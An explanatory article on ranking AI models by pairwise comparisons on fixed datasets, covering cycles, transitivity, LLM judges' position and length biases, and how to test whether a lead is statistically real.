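# Ranking AI models by pairwise preference on a fixed dataset: noise, cycles and dependence on the data

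## What it means to rank models by who wins more comparisons

Ranking by pairwise preference orders AI models by comparing their answers two at a time. Two models answer the same prompt, a judge (a person or another language model) picks the better answer, and the model that wins on more prompts ranks higher. Evaluators mostly use this method for open-ended requests, such as drafting a letter or explaining a proof, where several quite different answers may be good and no answer key exists. Picking the better of two answers is also easier for the judge than grading each one. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, collected votes from about 90,000 people and chose comparisons because it is hard to get so many people to apply the same grading rubric.

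Often the prompts come from a stored set that stays the same for every comparison, and sometimes the answers or the verdicts are in storage as well. Such a set is a fixed dataset. Suppose that three models, A, B and C, answer the same 100 stored prompts, and that each answer has a quality score out of 10. The judge knows good answers from bad but reports only which of two is better, so the scores stay in the background. The prompts are of three kinds:

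| Number of prompts | Quality of A | Quality of B | Quality of C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9 | 8 | 3 | A, B, C |
| 35 | 5 | 7 | 6 | B, C, A |
| 25 | 7 | 2 | 8 | C, A, B |

A gives a better answer than B on the groups of 40 and 25 prompts, so A beats B by 65 to 35. B gives a better answer than C on the groups of 40 and 35, so B beats C by 75 to 25. C gives a better answer than A on the groups of 35 and 25, so C beats A by 60 to 40. This last result contradicts the order A, B, C that the first two suggest.

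A, B and C form a cycle, a group of three or more models in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. No ranking of them agrees with all three results.

### From verdicts to an ordering

The win rate of one model against another is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers its answer, with a tie counting as half. A's win rate against B is 65 percent. The win matrix is the table of win rates for every pair, and for the example it looks like this (each row gives one model's win rates against the models in the columns):

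| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 65% | 40% |
| B | 35% | – | 75% |
| C | 60% | 25% | – |

Chiang and colleagues define the win matrix slightly differently, as the probability that a person prefers one model to another when shown the pair. Votes on a public website can only estimate that probability, because new prompts keep arriving, but a fixed dataset with a verdict for each prompt and pair lets us calculate the matrix by counting the stored verdicts.

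The sign ordering keeps only the winner of each pair. For prompt number i, let vᵢ be +1 if the judge prefers X's answer, −1 if the judge prefers Y's, and 0 for a tie. With n prompts, the place of X relative to Y is

sign( (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n )

A result of +1 puts X above Y, −1 puts Y above X, and 0 is a tie. The average for A and B is (65 − 35)/100 = 0.30, so A goes above B. The win rate is always one half plus half of this average (here 0.50 + 0.15 = 0.65), so the average is positive exactly when the win rate is above one half.

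Ranking models by who wins more comparisons ignores the size of the differences between them. Each verdict records which answer was better but not by how much, and the sign of the average verdict is the same for a lead of 51 to 49 as for one of 99 to 1. Suppose A's answers are six points better than C's on 40 prompts, and C's are one point better on the other 60. C ranks above A, which is the right result for someone who wants the model more likely to give the better answer to a prompt from this set, but a poor one for someone who mainly wants to avoid bad answers.

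In every sign ordering, any pair of models gets a winner or a tie, and swapping the two models reverses the result. The reversal depends on the verdicts being symmetric. In *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) distinguish symmetric comparisons, where "X against Y" and "Y against X" mean the same thing, from asymmetric ones such as football matches, where one team plays at home. A judge with position bias, a tendency to favour the answer in a particular place, makes every comparison asymmetric in a similar way. Evaluators can restore the symmetry by showing each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the verdicts.

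The sign ordering may not be transitive. An ordering is transitive if X is above Z whenever X is above Y and Y is above Z. The most obvious failure is a cycle. An exact tie can cause a milder failure. If X beats Y, Y beats Z, and X and Z tie, the ordering is not transitive even though it has no cycle.

### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Statisticians use conditions of increasing strictness to describe how orderly a win matrix is. Weak stochastic transitivity holds if the models can be ranked so that none has a win rate below 50 percent against a model ranked lower. This condition rules out only cycles. For example, suppose X beats Y 70 percent of the time, Y beats Z 80 percent, and X beats Z 60 percent. Weak stochastic transitivity holds because the ranking X, Y, Z agrees with all three results.

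Strong stochastic transitivity also requires X's win rate over Z to be at least as large as both intermediate win rates. Here that means at least 80 percent, so 60 percent is not enough. Rastogi and colleagues also define a moderate condition, which requires X's win rate over Z to reach only the smaller of the two, here 70 percent. The strong condition implies the moderate one, which implies the weak one. The win matrix for A, B and C fails all three conditions, because A beats B in 65 percent of comparisons and B beats C in 75 percent, but A beats C in only 40 percent.

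Authors do not always mean the same thing by a violation of transitivity. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo compare the answers of 20 models, including itself. GPT-4-Turbo won 50 percent of comparisons against GPT-4o and 72 percent against Claude 3 Opus, while GPT-4o won 68 percent against Claude 3 Opus. Xu and colleagues count this as a subtle violation, because two models that tie with each other ought to do equally well against a third. These three figures satisfy even strong stochastic transitivity, but they do not exactly fit the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that gives each competitor a single strength and makes the win probability depend on the difference between two strengths.

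### What a fixed dataset holds fixed

Some datasets store only prompts, so the models have to answer them again in every run. Because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, the win rates can change between runs even though the prompts are the same.

Many benchmarks store the answers too. AlpacaEval, a tool for testing how well chat models follow instructions, pairs saved answers from the model under test with saved answers from a reference model. The judge's verdicts can still vary. In a check reported in the tool's documentation, its original GPT-4 judge gave four verdicts on each pair of answers, with the order of the answers shuffled. One verdict disagreed with the majority of the other three about 15 percent of the time. The figure was 34 percent for human judges, with four different people judging each pair. Xu and colleagues set their judge's temperature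 (the setting that controls randomness) to zero and still called it twice for each order of the answers, because the service could return different results for identical requests.

Finally, a dataset may store the verdicts themselves. AlpacaEval saves each verdict and reuses it when the same comparison comes up again. A larger example is Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a complete table of GPT-4's judgements on 72 models and 500 prompts. Stored verdicts make the ranking perfectly repeatable, but they record only one round of judging. Because the judge's verdicts vary, a second round might have reversed the order of two close models.

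### One baseline or many pairs

A baseline ranking orders models by their win rates against one chosen reference model. For 20 models, this takes 19 pairings, whereas a round robin, which compares every model with every other, takes 190. Several well-known benchmarks use a baseline ranking because it needs fewer pairings.

AlpacaEval works this way. Its first version used text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, as the baseline, and GPT-4 had a win rate of 95.3 percent and Claude 88.4 percent. Version 2.0 changed the baseline to GPT-4 Turbo and replaced the plain verdict with a graded preference, which the tool computes from the probabilities the judge assigns to the two options.

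Arena-Hard is a later and harder test of the same design. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang et al., 2024) starts from 200,000 prompts that people typed into a public website, uses a language model to filter them for difficulty and clarity, and keeps 500. The baseline is GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4. A judge model compares each answer with the baseline's on a five-point scale, once in each order, which makes 1,000 judgements per model. A heavy defeat counts more than a narrow one on this scale, so this ranking too is not a pure count of wins.

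A baseline ranking fills in only one column of the win matrix. It can never display a cycle, because it sorts the models by a single number, and the hidden pairings may not agree with the result. In the worked example the choice of baseline settles everything:

| Baseline | Win rates against it (the baseline itself at 50%) | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|
| A | C 60%, B 35% | C, A, B |
| B | A 65%, C 25% | A, B, C |
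| C | B 75%, A 40% | B, C, A |

A baseline ranking can mislead even without a cycle. In the case above, X beats Y in 70 percent of comparisons, Y beats Z in 80 percent and X beats Z in 60 percent. A ranking with Z as the baseline puts Y first, although X beats Y easily. Strong stochastic transitivity would rule this out, and anyone who uses a baseline ranking to predict which of two models would win is assuming something close to that condition.

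The best-known comparison of many pairs is Chatbot Arena, the website that supplied Arena-Hard's prompts. It began at UC Berkeley in 2023 and was later renamed LMArena, then Arena. A visitor types any prompt, two models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one of them. Chiang and colleagues also describe options for a tie and for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It draws pairs at random instead of testing every pair on the same prompts. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy of April 2026, provides for drawing new and leading models more often and then reweighting the votes to compensate. Each vote concerns a different prompt, so the votes comparing A with B come from different prompts than the votes comparing B with C. The site is a live test, but any stored batch of its votes is a fixed dataset.

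Arena is now a company, and Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, put its annualised revenue at 100 million dollars and its side-by-side evaluations at more than 10 million. According to Arena's *FAQ*, it computes its rankings with the Bradley-Terry model and counts only votes on anonymous models. It has separate leaderboards for text, images, video, web search and other uses. Some newer ones have moved away from votes. For example, a ranking of AI agents launched in June 2026 uses signs of success or failure in people's sessions, such as file downloads and retries, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

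### Scalar scores

Both designs usually give each model a single numerical score, such as a win rate against a baseline or a Bradley-Terry strength. Chiang and colleagues define a model's rank as one plus the number of models with a higher score, so models with equal scores share a rank. Such a ranking is transitive whatever the data, because "greater than" is transitive for numbers.

A scalar score can also be computed without comparisons, for example by averaging the quality of each model's answers. In the worked example, the averages are 7.10 for A, 6.15 for B and 5.30 for C, which gives the order A, B, C. This order puts C last, even though C beats one of the other models on 60 of the 100 prompts. Both measures are correct, but the averages take into account how much better one answer is than another, while the win counts only record how often it is better.

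### Where a misleading order can come from

When a pairwise ranking looks odd or changes from one run to the next, the simplest explanation is that there were too few comparisons. Li and colleagues note that randomness in human and machine judgements often makes it hard to tell a real difference between similar models from noise. The choice of prompts adds more noise. If someone drew ten of the 100 prompts in the example and A happened to be best on six of them, A would beat both rivals, B would beat C, and the cycle would disappear. Using more prompts reduces this kind of error.

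Adding prompts helps much less when the judge contradicts itself. A judge may prefer A's answer to B's, B's to C's and C's to A's on the same prompt, or change its verdict when the answers swap places. If these contradictions lean in one direction, more prompts will only reproduce that bias. They can still have little effect on comparisons between whole models. Xu and colleagues found such contradictions on individual prompts, but no cycles among their 20 models after averaging over both answer orders. A few cycles appeared when they used a single call per comparison with the answers in random order. This suggests that some cycles in published win matrices come from careless judging, though the evidence covers only one judge and one set of prompts.

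The cycle between A, B and C has a different cause. The models are good at different things, so their ranking changes from prompt to prompt. The judge in the example makes no errors and is consistent on every prompt, so improving the judge would not remove the cycle. Adding more prompts in the same proportions would leave the win rates at 65, 75 and 60 percent, and would only make it more certain that the cycle is real.

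## Collecting the judgements, and how judges contradict themselves

Real judges, unlike the one in the worked example, make mistakes. Evaluators can collect the verdicts in ways that reduce some of these errors, but every precaution has a drawback.

### A person or a model as judge

The main argument for model judges is that they are cheaper and faster than human experts. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a test of judges from 650 questions with six answers each. Comparing every pair of answers in both orders takes 650 × 15 × 2 = 19,500 judgements. They estimate that a cheap model could do this in less than an hour for less than 7 dollars, while human experts would take about 100 days and cost about 82,000 dollars. When they timed 20 graduate-level annotators, a comparison took 7.3 minutes on average if the answers came from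 models of very different strength, and 10.4 minutes if they all came from the same model.

Human verdicts are not especially steady either. When Feng and colleagues reversed the order of two answers, the human verdicts differed on 14.5 percent of the easy pairs and 33.2 percent of the hard ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the steadiest of 13 models, the figures were 7.2 and 25.0 percent. The comparison is unfair to the humans because different people judged the two orders, so the human figures also include disagreement between people. Even so, ten of the 13 models were less consistent than the humans on the hard pairs.

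A bigger worry is that a model judge may favour different answers from the people it stands in for. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five recent models re-judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine models and compared the results with the original human votes. The last column of the table gives Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that is 1 when they are identical and −1 when one reverses the other.

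| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Ties after combining both orders | Same result in three runs | Rank correlation with human votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 11.6% | 86.8% | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.6% | 13.3% | 84.5% | 0.67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.0% | 17.5% | 94.2% | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5% | 22.1% | 80.7% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 85.8% | 14.9% | 100% | 0.89 |

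On individual comparisons all five agreed with the human voter only a little more often than chance. For whole models the choice of judge mattered enormously. There were 23 pairs of models between which the voters had a clear favourite. Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably found that favourite from 25 verdicts on 22 of the 23 pairs, whereas human votes needed samples of 50 or more on eight pairs. A model judge can therefore be less noisy than a crowd. GPT-6 Luna did not reliably find the favourite on 16 of the pairs at any sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts. More verdicts do not help when the judge's taste is different. (Nor does this prove that Luna judges badly, since the standard here is what visitors to a website happened to like.)

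Adding a second judge from another company is of limited help. Haiku and Luna agreed on a statistically significant winner for only eight of the 23 pairs, and were right on seven of those. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23, but both were wrong on one. A majority vote of all five judges reached a rank correlation of 0.78, lower than the best single judges. Han and Kim also found that Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured models from their own companies more than the voters did, which is a reason to pick a judge whose maker has no model in the comparison.

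### Showing each pair in both orders

Showing both orders doubles the number of calls and removes most of the harm from position bias. Suppose the judge in the worked example picks whichever answer comes first on 30 of the 100 prompts and judges the other 70 correctly. C has the better answer on 18 of those 30 and on 42 of the other 70. If A's answer always comes first, A wins all 30 plus 28 of the rest and wrongly beats C by 58 to 42. If the judge sees both orders, each model wins once on each of the 30 prompts, so those prompts count as ties and C wins by 57 to 43.

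The right model wins again, but its lead shrinks from 20 points to 14. Averaging over both orders discards the verdicts that depended on position, but cannot recover a better judge's verdicts. Choosing the order at random requires half as many judgements and gives the same result on average, but the outcome then depends on 30 random choices, which typically move it by about three prompts in either direction.

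Position bias remains common in recent judges. In the table above, the verdict changed with the order of the answers in 11 to 22 percent of comparisons. The rates are higher when the answers are alike and the judge has to choose one. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 newspaper articles at equal length, then had four judges compare the summaries. Reversing the order flipped the verdict on 24 percent of pairs with the steadiest judge, GPT-OSS-120b, and on up to 53 percent with DeepSeek-V3.1.

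The direction of the bias is hard to predict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly chose the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, while GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17 of 29, which could be chance. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, GPT-4o-mini favoured the last answer instead, choosing it both times in 273 of the 329 cases that showed bias. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 such cases and chose the last answer in 794 of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142, and its overall bias was close to zero.

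Zarei and colleagues offer an explanation for part of this. They placed the article either before or after the two summaries, and in seven of eight combinations of judge and layout the bias favoured the summary next to the article. With the article at the end, DeepSeek-V3.1 showed a bias towards the last summary 3.6 times as often as towards the first. With the article at the beginning, it favoured the first summary 52 times as often as the last. So evaluators cannot measure a judge's position bias once and subtract it from verdicts collected with a different prompt, but they can show the judge both orders, which works whichever position the bias favours.

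### Allowing ties or forcing a choice

When a judge has to pick a winner, the order of the answers may decide close comparisons. Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option and had the judge reflect before deciding. Disagreement between the two orders fell by 44 to 65 percent in all eight combinations, but the judge's output is longer and fewer comparisons produce a winner. The ties don't put either model at a disadvantage in a win rate, because each tie counts as half a win for both.

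Ties create contradictions of their own. Suppose three answers have qualities of 7.8, 7.4 and 7.0, and the judge notices only differences of more than half a point. It will call the first two equal and the last two equal, yet prefer the first to the third. This breaks transitivity even though the judge applies the same threshold to every pair.

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that contradictions of this kind outnumber the circular ones. The study had judges compare answers to the same question in sets of four or five, recorded a tie whenever the verdict on a pair changed with the order of the answers, and counted the sets with at least one violation. Among sets of five, the share with a violation was 15.2 percent with Llama-3.1-70B as judge, 24.3 percent with GPT-4o and 54.7 percent with the small Llama-3.2-3B. A set of five contains ten trios, so these rates are much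 higher than the rate per trio would be.

Their remedy adds up the probabilities that the judge assigns to a win, a tie and a loss across both orders, then takes the most probable outcome. Violations in sets of five fell to 4.4 percent for Llama-3.1-70B and 6.0 percent for GPT-4o. Much of this improvement presumably comes from having fewer ties. Agreement with the human-checked verdicts rose less, from 80.4 to 81.6 percent for Llama-3.1-70B and from 78.7 to 81.5 percent for GPT-4o. The method needs no calls beyond those for the two orders, but it needs access to the judge's probabilities.

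### Repeating calls

Asking the same question again reduces random variation in the verdicts, but not a bias that is the same every time. The cost rises in proportion to the number of calls. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave identical results in three runs on every comparison that Han and Kim repeated, but its verdict changed with the order of the answers on 14 percent of the full set. An evaluator who makes two calls per pair should therefore use the second to test the reverse order.

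Feng and colleagues tested several other ways of using more computation on each verdict. With a panel of three strong models, 24.5 percent of verdicts on hard pairs changed with the order of the answers, compared with 25.0 percent for the panel's best member alone. Debates between several copies of one model usually made verdicts less consistent. A method that needed less computation worked better: the judge wrote its criteria once for each question and applied them to every pair of answers, which reduced inconsistency between the two orders by 16 percent. Feng and colleagues suggest that a judge without fixed criteria may look for different things depending on which two answers it sees.

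### Controlling for length

Judges tend to prefer longer answers. On the first drafts that Zarei and colleagues collected, the longer summary won 74 percent of the comparisons that had a winner, although the winner and loser differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. They then had the models rewrite each summary until it was close to a tenth of the article's length, and the longer summary still won 57 percent of the time.

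Some of the drop may not have been bias, since a longer summary may have contained more of the article and deserved to win. But some of the preference for length does seem to be a mistake. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), a study of long answers to factual questions, GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice 419 times, picking the longer answer in 248 cases and the shorter one in 171. Llama-4 Scout's disagreements were nearly balanced, with 232 for the longer answer and 199 for the shorter.

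Rewriting drafts to fit the target length requires extra generations. It also changes what is being tested, because models that cannot keep to a length limit get help they would not have in ordinary use. Before rewriting, 60 percent of GPT-OSS-120b's drafts were within a tenth of the target length, compared with only 7 percent of GLM-4.5-Air's.

Stored answers cannot be rewritten, so AlpacaEval uses a statistical model to estimate what the verdicts would have been at equal length. This correction needs no new verdicts, and according to Xu and colleagues it raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 81.4 to 95.0 percent. But the Chatbot Arena ranking they used had also been adjusted for style, so the higher figure partly measures agreement between two adjusted rankings.

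### Contradictions on a single prompt

These precautions don't guarantee that a judge's verdicts on different pairs are consistent. Xu and colleagues tested this on AlpacaEval's prompts with two judges widely used at the time, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. For each pair of answers, they averaged over both orders the probability that the judge gave to each answer, and counted an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie. They then counted the prompts on which the verdicts on three models broke transitivity, either through a cycle or a combination of wins and ties.

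To see whether closeness matters, they chose four trios by their win rates on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. In the table, the figures in brackets are the rates when only a probability of exactly one half counts as a tie. Such ties almost never occur, so these figures are close to the share of outright cycles.

| Gaps between the models | Trio, with leaderboard win rates | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
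|---|---|---|---|
| Both wide | GPT-4o (51.3), Qwen1.5-72B (26.5), Mistral-7B (14.7) | 3.98% (0.25%) | 21.37% (1.12%) |
| Wide, then narrow | GPT-4o (51.3), Qwen1.5-72B (26.5), Claude 3 Sonnet (25.6) | 5.96% (1.24%) | 22.48% (0.25%) |
| Narrow, then wide | Yi-34B (29.7), Qwen1.5-72B (26.5), Mistral-7B (14.7) | 3.98% (0.99%) | 22.86% (1.86%) |
| Both narrow | Qwen1.5-72B (26.5), Claude 3 Sonnet (25.6), GPT-4-0314 (22.1) | 8.45% (2.86%) | 20.87% (1.99%) |

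GPT-4-Turbo contradicted itself most when all three models were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo contradicted itself on more than a fifth of the prompts, however close the models were, but hardly any of its contradictions were cycles. Position bias explains this. On over 96 percent of the prompts, at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places. Averaging two opposite verdicts gives a probability near one half, so position bias produces many ties, which are inconsistent with the remaining wins.

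Position bias is closely tied to GPT-4-Turbo's contradictions as well. In the trio with two narrow gaps, changing the order of the answers left all three verdicts unchanged on 217 of the 805 prompts, and only one of the 68 contradictions occurred on those 217. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is not the only cause, because some contradictions remain without it, but for this trio that conclusion rests on a single prompt. They suspect that the judge applies different criteria to different pairs. Position bias may not have caused the other 67 contradictions either, since answers of nearly equal quality would produce both unstable verdicts and contradictions.

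Showing both orders instead of a random one reduced contradictions by 17 to 44 percent for GPT-4-Turbo, the better judge. The reduction was smallest for the three closest models. GPT-3.5-Turbo contradicted itself slightly more often, because switching the order turned one-sided verdicts into ties.

Xu and colleagues also tried different instructions on the closest trio of models. When GPT-4-Turbo had to write out its reasoning first, its verdicts stayed the same more often when the order of the answers changed, but the number of prompts with a contradiction rose from 68 to 153. Giving it a checklist of yes-or-no questions, without the reasoning, reduced the number only slightly, to 64. They report that allowing ties increased contradictions, but this depends on what counts as a tie. When they added a tie option to the reasoning prompt, contradictions rose from 47 to 92 if only exact halves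 count as ties, but fell from 153 to 144 if near-halves also count.

Other evidence on reasoning is mixed. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120b became more consistent when it reasoned for longer. But Wang and colleagues found violations in 45 percent of sets of four with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained for reasoning, compared with 20 percent with the ordinary version. They suspect that training on mathematics damaged the model's ability to judge.

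When Xu and colleagues added up the verdicts for whole models, cycles appeared only if they kept a single call per comparison. In one such cycle, Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. Cycles between whole models are rare because the verdicts on a single prompt seldom form one. Even in the worst trio, GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts formed outright cycles on only 23 prompts. Those prompts supply less than 3 percent of the verdicts on each pair, so even if all 23 cycles ran in the same direction, they could reverse only a very close result.

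### What newer judges do

GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo are now several generations old. Studies of later judges report contradiction rates from zero to 68 percent, largely because the studies count different things.

Jahan and colleagues counted only outright cycles, and found them in 4.7 percent of trios with GPT-4o as judge, 12.2 percent with Llama-4 Scout and 15.3 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They took the majority of three calls for each pair but tested the effect of answer order separately, so position bias may have produced some of these cycles. They also excluded trios in which one answer won both of the first two comparisons, because no third verdict could then complete a cycle, and this exclusion raises the percentages.

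Zarei and colleagues used a much stricter filter, keeping only trios in which the judge picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. In each of the eight combinations of judge and layout, at most 1.7 percent of these trios contained a cycle, and in four combinations none did. However, few trios passed the filter, only 117 to 161 out of 800 in the worst cases, so it had already removed most of the hard comparisons.

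Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, asked whether a low average rate of cycles might hide problems on particular prompts. Four judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents, with three calls per pair. When they compared the summaries for coherence, 0.8 to 4.1 percent of trios were cycles, depending on the judge. Across all the qualities tested, between a third and two thirds of the documents had at least one cycle.

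The second result is less serious than it sounds, because eight summaries form 56 trios, so even a rate of 0.8 percent means about one cycle for every two documents. But cycles were much more common on some documents than on others. On one document, 30 percent of the trios were cycles with Mistral-Small-3.1 as judge. When Gupta and Kumar changed as few verdicts as possible to remove all cycles, the resulting rankings overall agreed with human ratings no better than a simple count of wins did.

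In Feng and colleagues' data, changes of order again account for nearly all the inconsistency. They calculated how many of the 30 verdicts on six answers (15 pairs, two orders) would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard questions, the average was 4.1. Each pair whose verdicts conflict between the two orders requires at least one change, and 25 percent of the 15 pairs conflicted, which accounts for 3.75 changes. Contradictions between different pairs therefore added only about 0.3, compared with about 1.5 for human judges.

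*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest rate, 68 percent for Qwen2.5-Max. This is the share of answers that belong to some circular group, with ties counted as links. If X beats Y, Y beats Z, and X and Z tie, all three answers count. When each question has several answers, a few ties can put most of them in a circular group, so the figure is not comparable with a rate per trio.

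To train better judges, Yu and colleagues collected Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts, removed the roughly 20 percent that conflicted with a consistent ranking of the answers, and trained a smaller model on the rest. Its inconsistency rate was 50.5 percent, compared with 64.3 percent for the same model trained on all the verdicts. Removing a fifth of the data at random brought little or no improvement, so it mattered which verdicts were removed. But agreement with human judges rose only from 66.5 to 67.1 percent.

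### Whether the contradictions matter for the ranking

Like *ELSPR*, the table of five recent judges near the start of this section suggests that a more consistent judge is not always more accurate. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most consistent when the answers swapped places, but two cheaper models matched the human ranking better. A low contradiction rate may therefore not be a good reason to choose a judge, even though *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) sums up earlier research as finding that contradictions are common and worse for weaker judges.

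Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that the usual measures of consistency give too much weight to close pairs. When two texts are almost equally good, a judge that changes its verdict behaves roughly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, and over many comparisons these changes cancel out. When one text is far better, a wrong verdict is strong evidence of a real fault and can move a text a long way in the ranking. A simple consistency rate counts both errors equally. In their simulation, all the judges agree with human verdicts 60 percent of the time, but those whose errors fall mainly on pairs of very unequal quality produce clearly worse rankings.

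They then tested six small recent models from the GPT-5.4, Ministral and Gemma families on two collections of 200 texts with human ratings. One consists of school reading passages rated for how easy they are to understand, the other of student essays. Every judge saw each pair in both orders, and a change of verdict counted as a tie. Outright cycles made up 0.0 percent of trios for every judge on both collections. In nearly all violations, two pairs tied and the third did not. These violations made up 3.6 to 29.3 percent of trios and were more common when position bias was stronger.

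A judge's consistency on far-apart pairs predicted how well its ranking matched the human one, with a correlation of 0.897. For consistency on close pairs, the correlation was 0.245, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders on only 22 percent of the reading passages, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, yet their rankings matched the human one about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Gemma's few consistent verdicts were mostly on far-apart pairs, and those were enough to put the texts in roughly the right order.

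The argument is convincing on its main point, that evaluators should not reject a judge merely because it is inconsistent on close pairs. But the evidence is weaker than the correlations make it look. Six judges on two collections give only 12 data points, and Brocai and Becker acknowledge that a test of this size could easily miss a moderate effect. For example, the overall rate of violations had a correlation of −0.608 with ranking quality, and this too was not significant. Both collections also come from education, and neither involves a leaderboard of competing models.

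Users of a leaderboard often care most about the order of a few leading models, and Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs matter more there. But two models with similar overall results can give different answers, so comparing them isn't always hard. In the worked example, C beats A by only 60 to 40, yet A's answer is six points better on 40 of the prompts, and even a mediocre judge should get those right.

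## Deciding whether a lead is real

The sign ordering ignores the size of a lead, so when the win rate is near one half, a few prompts can decide which model ranks higher. This can happen even with a judge that never makes a mistake. Suppose such a judge compares X and Y, and X gives the better answer to 52 percent of all the prompts people might send. On a random set of 100 of these prompts, Y will come out ahead about 31 percent of the time, and the two will tie about 7 percent of the time. With 805 prompts, the size of AlpacaEval, Y will still come out ahead about 13 percent of the time.

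If the only question is which model won on these 100 stored prompts, C's 60 to 40 win over A answers it, and no test is needed. But evaluators usually want to know how the models would do on other prompts of the same sort. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. The standard error and the sign test, as evaluators normally use them, make the same assumption.

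### The standard error and the sign test

The standard error of a win rate measures how far it typically falls from the true value through the luck of the draw. For a win rate p on n independent prompts without ties, it is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

For C's win over A, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many prompts. The win rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95 percent confidence interval. If the comparison were repeated 100 times with fresh prompts, about 95 of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true win rate.

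The sign test starts by assuming that the two models are equally good. Each prompt is then like a fair coin toss, and the p-value is the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the observed one, in either direction.

| Result | Standard error (points) | 95% interval for the win rate | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B, 65 to 35 | 4.8 | 55.7% to 74.3% | 0.004 |
| B beats C, 75 to 25 | 4.3 | 66.5% to 83.5% | below 0.000001 |
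| C beats A, 60 to 40 | 4.9 | 50.4% to 69.6% | 0.057 |

By the usual convention, a p-value below 0.05, the first two leads are real and C's lead over A is unproven. The interval for C just excludes 50 percent even though the sign test just misses the threshold, because the interval is approximate and the sign test is exact. One more win for C, 61 to 39, would have lowered the p-value to 0.035, so it matters little which side of the threshold this result falls on.

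The sign test excludes ties. With W wins and L losses, the test statistic is approximately (W − L) / √(W + L). *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows that the bootstrap, which redraws the questions at random many times, gives nearly the same answer. A model with 40 wins, 20 losses and 40 ties has a win rate of 60 percent, like C, if each tie counts as half a win. But its p-value is about 0.01, because a tie adds less spread than a win and a loss that cancel out.

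Ties caused by position bias do weaken the evidence, because they replace wins and losses. In the earlier example, where the judge picked the first answer on 30 prompts, showing it both orders gives C 42 wins, 28 losses and 30 ties against A, and the p-value rises from 0.057 to about 0.12.

### How many prompts a small lead needs

Miller gives a formula for the number of questions a comparison needs, which simplifies when each verdict is +1 or −1. The average verdict d is twice the win rate minus one, so a win rate of 52 percent means d = 0.04. When the models are close, a single verdict has a variance of nearly 1, and the average of n verdicts has a standard error of about 1/√n.

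To pass the test at the 5 percent level, the observed average has to exceed 1.96/√n. To pass it 80 percent of the time, the true d has to lie another 0.84/√n above that line. This gives d = 2.80/√n, and therefore

n = (2.80 / d)² ≈ 7.85 / d²

For a 52 percent win rate, n is 7.85/0.0016, or about 4,900 prompts. A 55 percent win rate needs about 780, and a 60 percent win rate about 190.

On a fixed dataset, the number of prompts determines the smallest lead that the test will usually detect. That lead is a true win rate of about 64 percent with 100 prompts, 56 percent with 500, and 55 percent with 805. If C's true win rate over A is 60 percent, a test on 100 prompts will produce a significant result only 46 percent of the time, so C's failure to pass is poor evidence that its lead is due to chance.

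### Where the noise comes from

A verdict could have been different if the dataset had contained a different prompt, if either model had answered the same prompt differently, or if the judge had given a different verdict on the same two answers. When each prompt has one pair of answers and one verdict, the ordinary standard error covers all three sources of variation, since each adds to the spread of the verdicts. It does not cover the judge's general biases, which push every comparison in the same direction.

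| Source of noise | More prompts | More answers per prompt | More calls to the same judge | More judges or wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompts | reduces it | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Sampled answers | reduces it | reduces it | no effect | no effect |
| Judge's random variation | reduces it | reduces it | reduces it | reduces it |
| Judge's leanings, wording of its instructions | no effect | no effect | no effect | reduces it |

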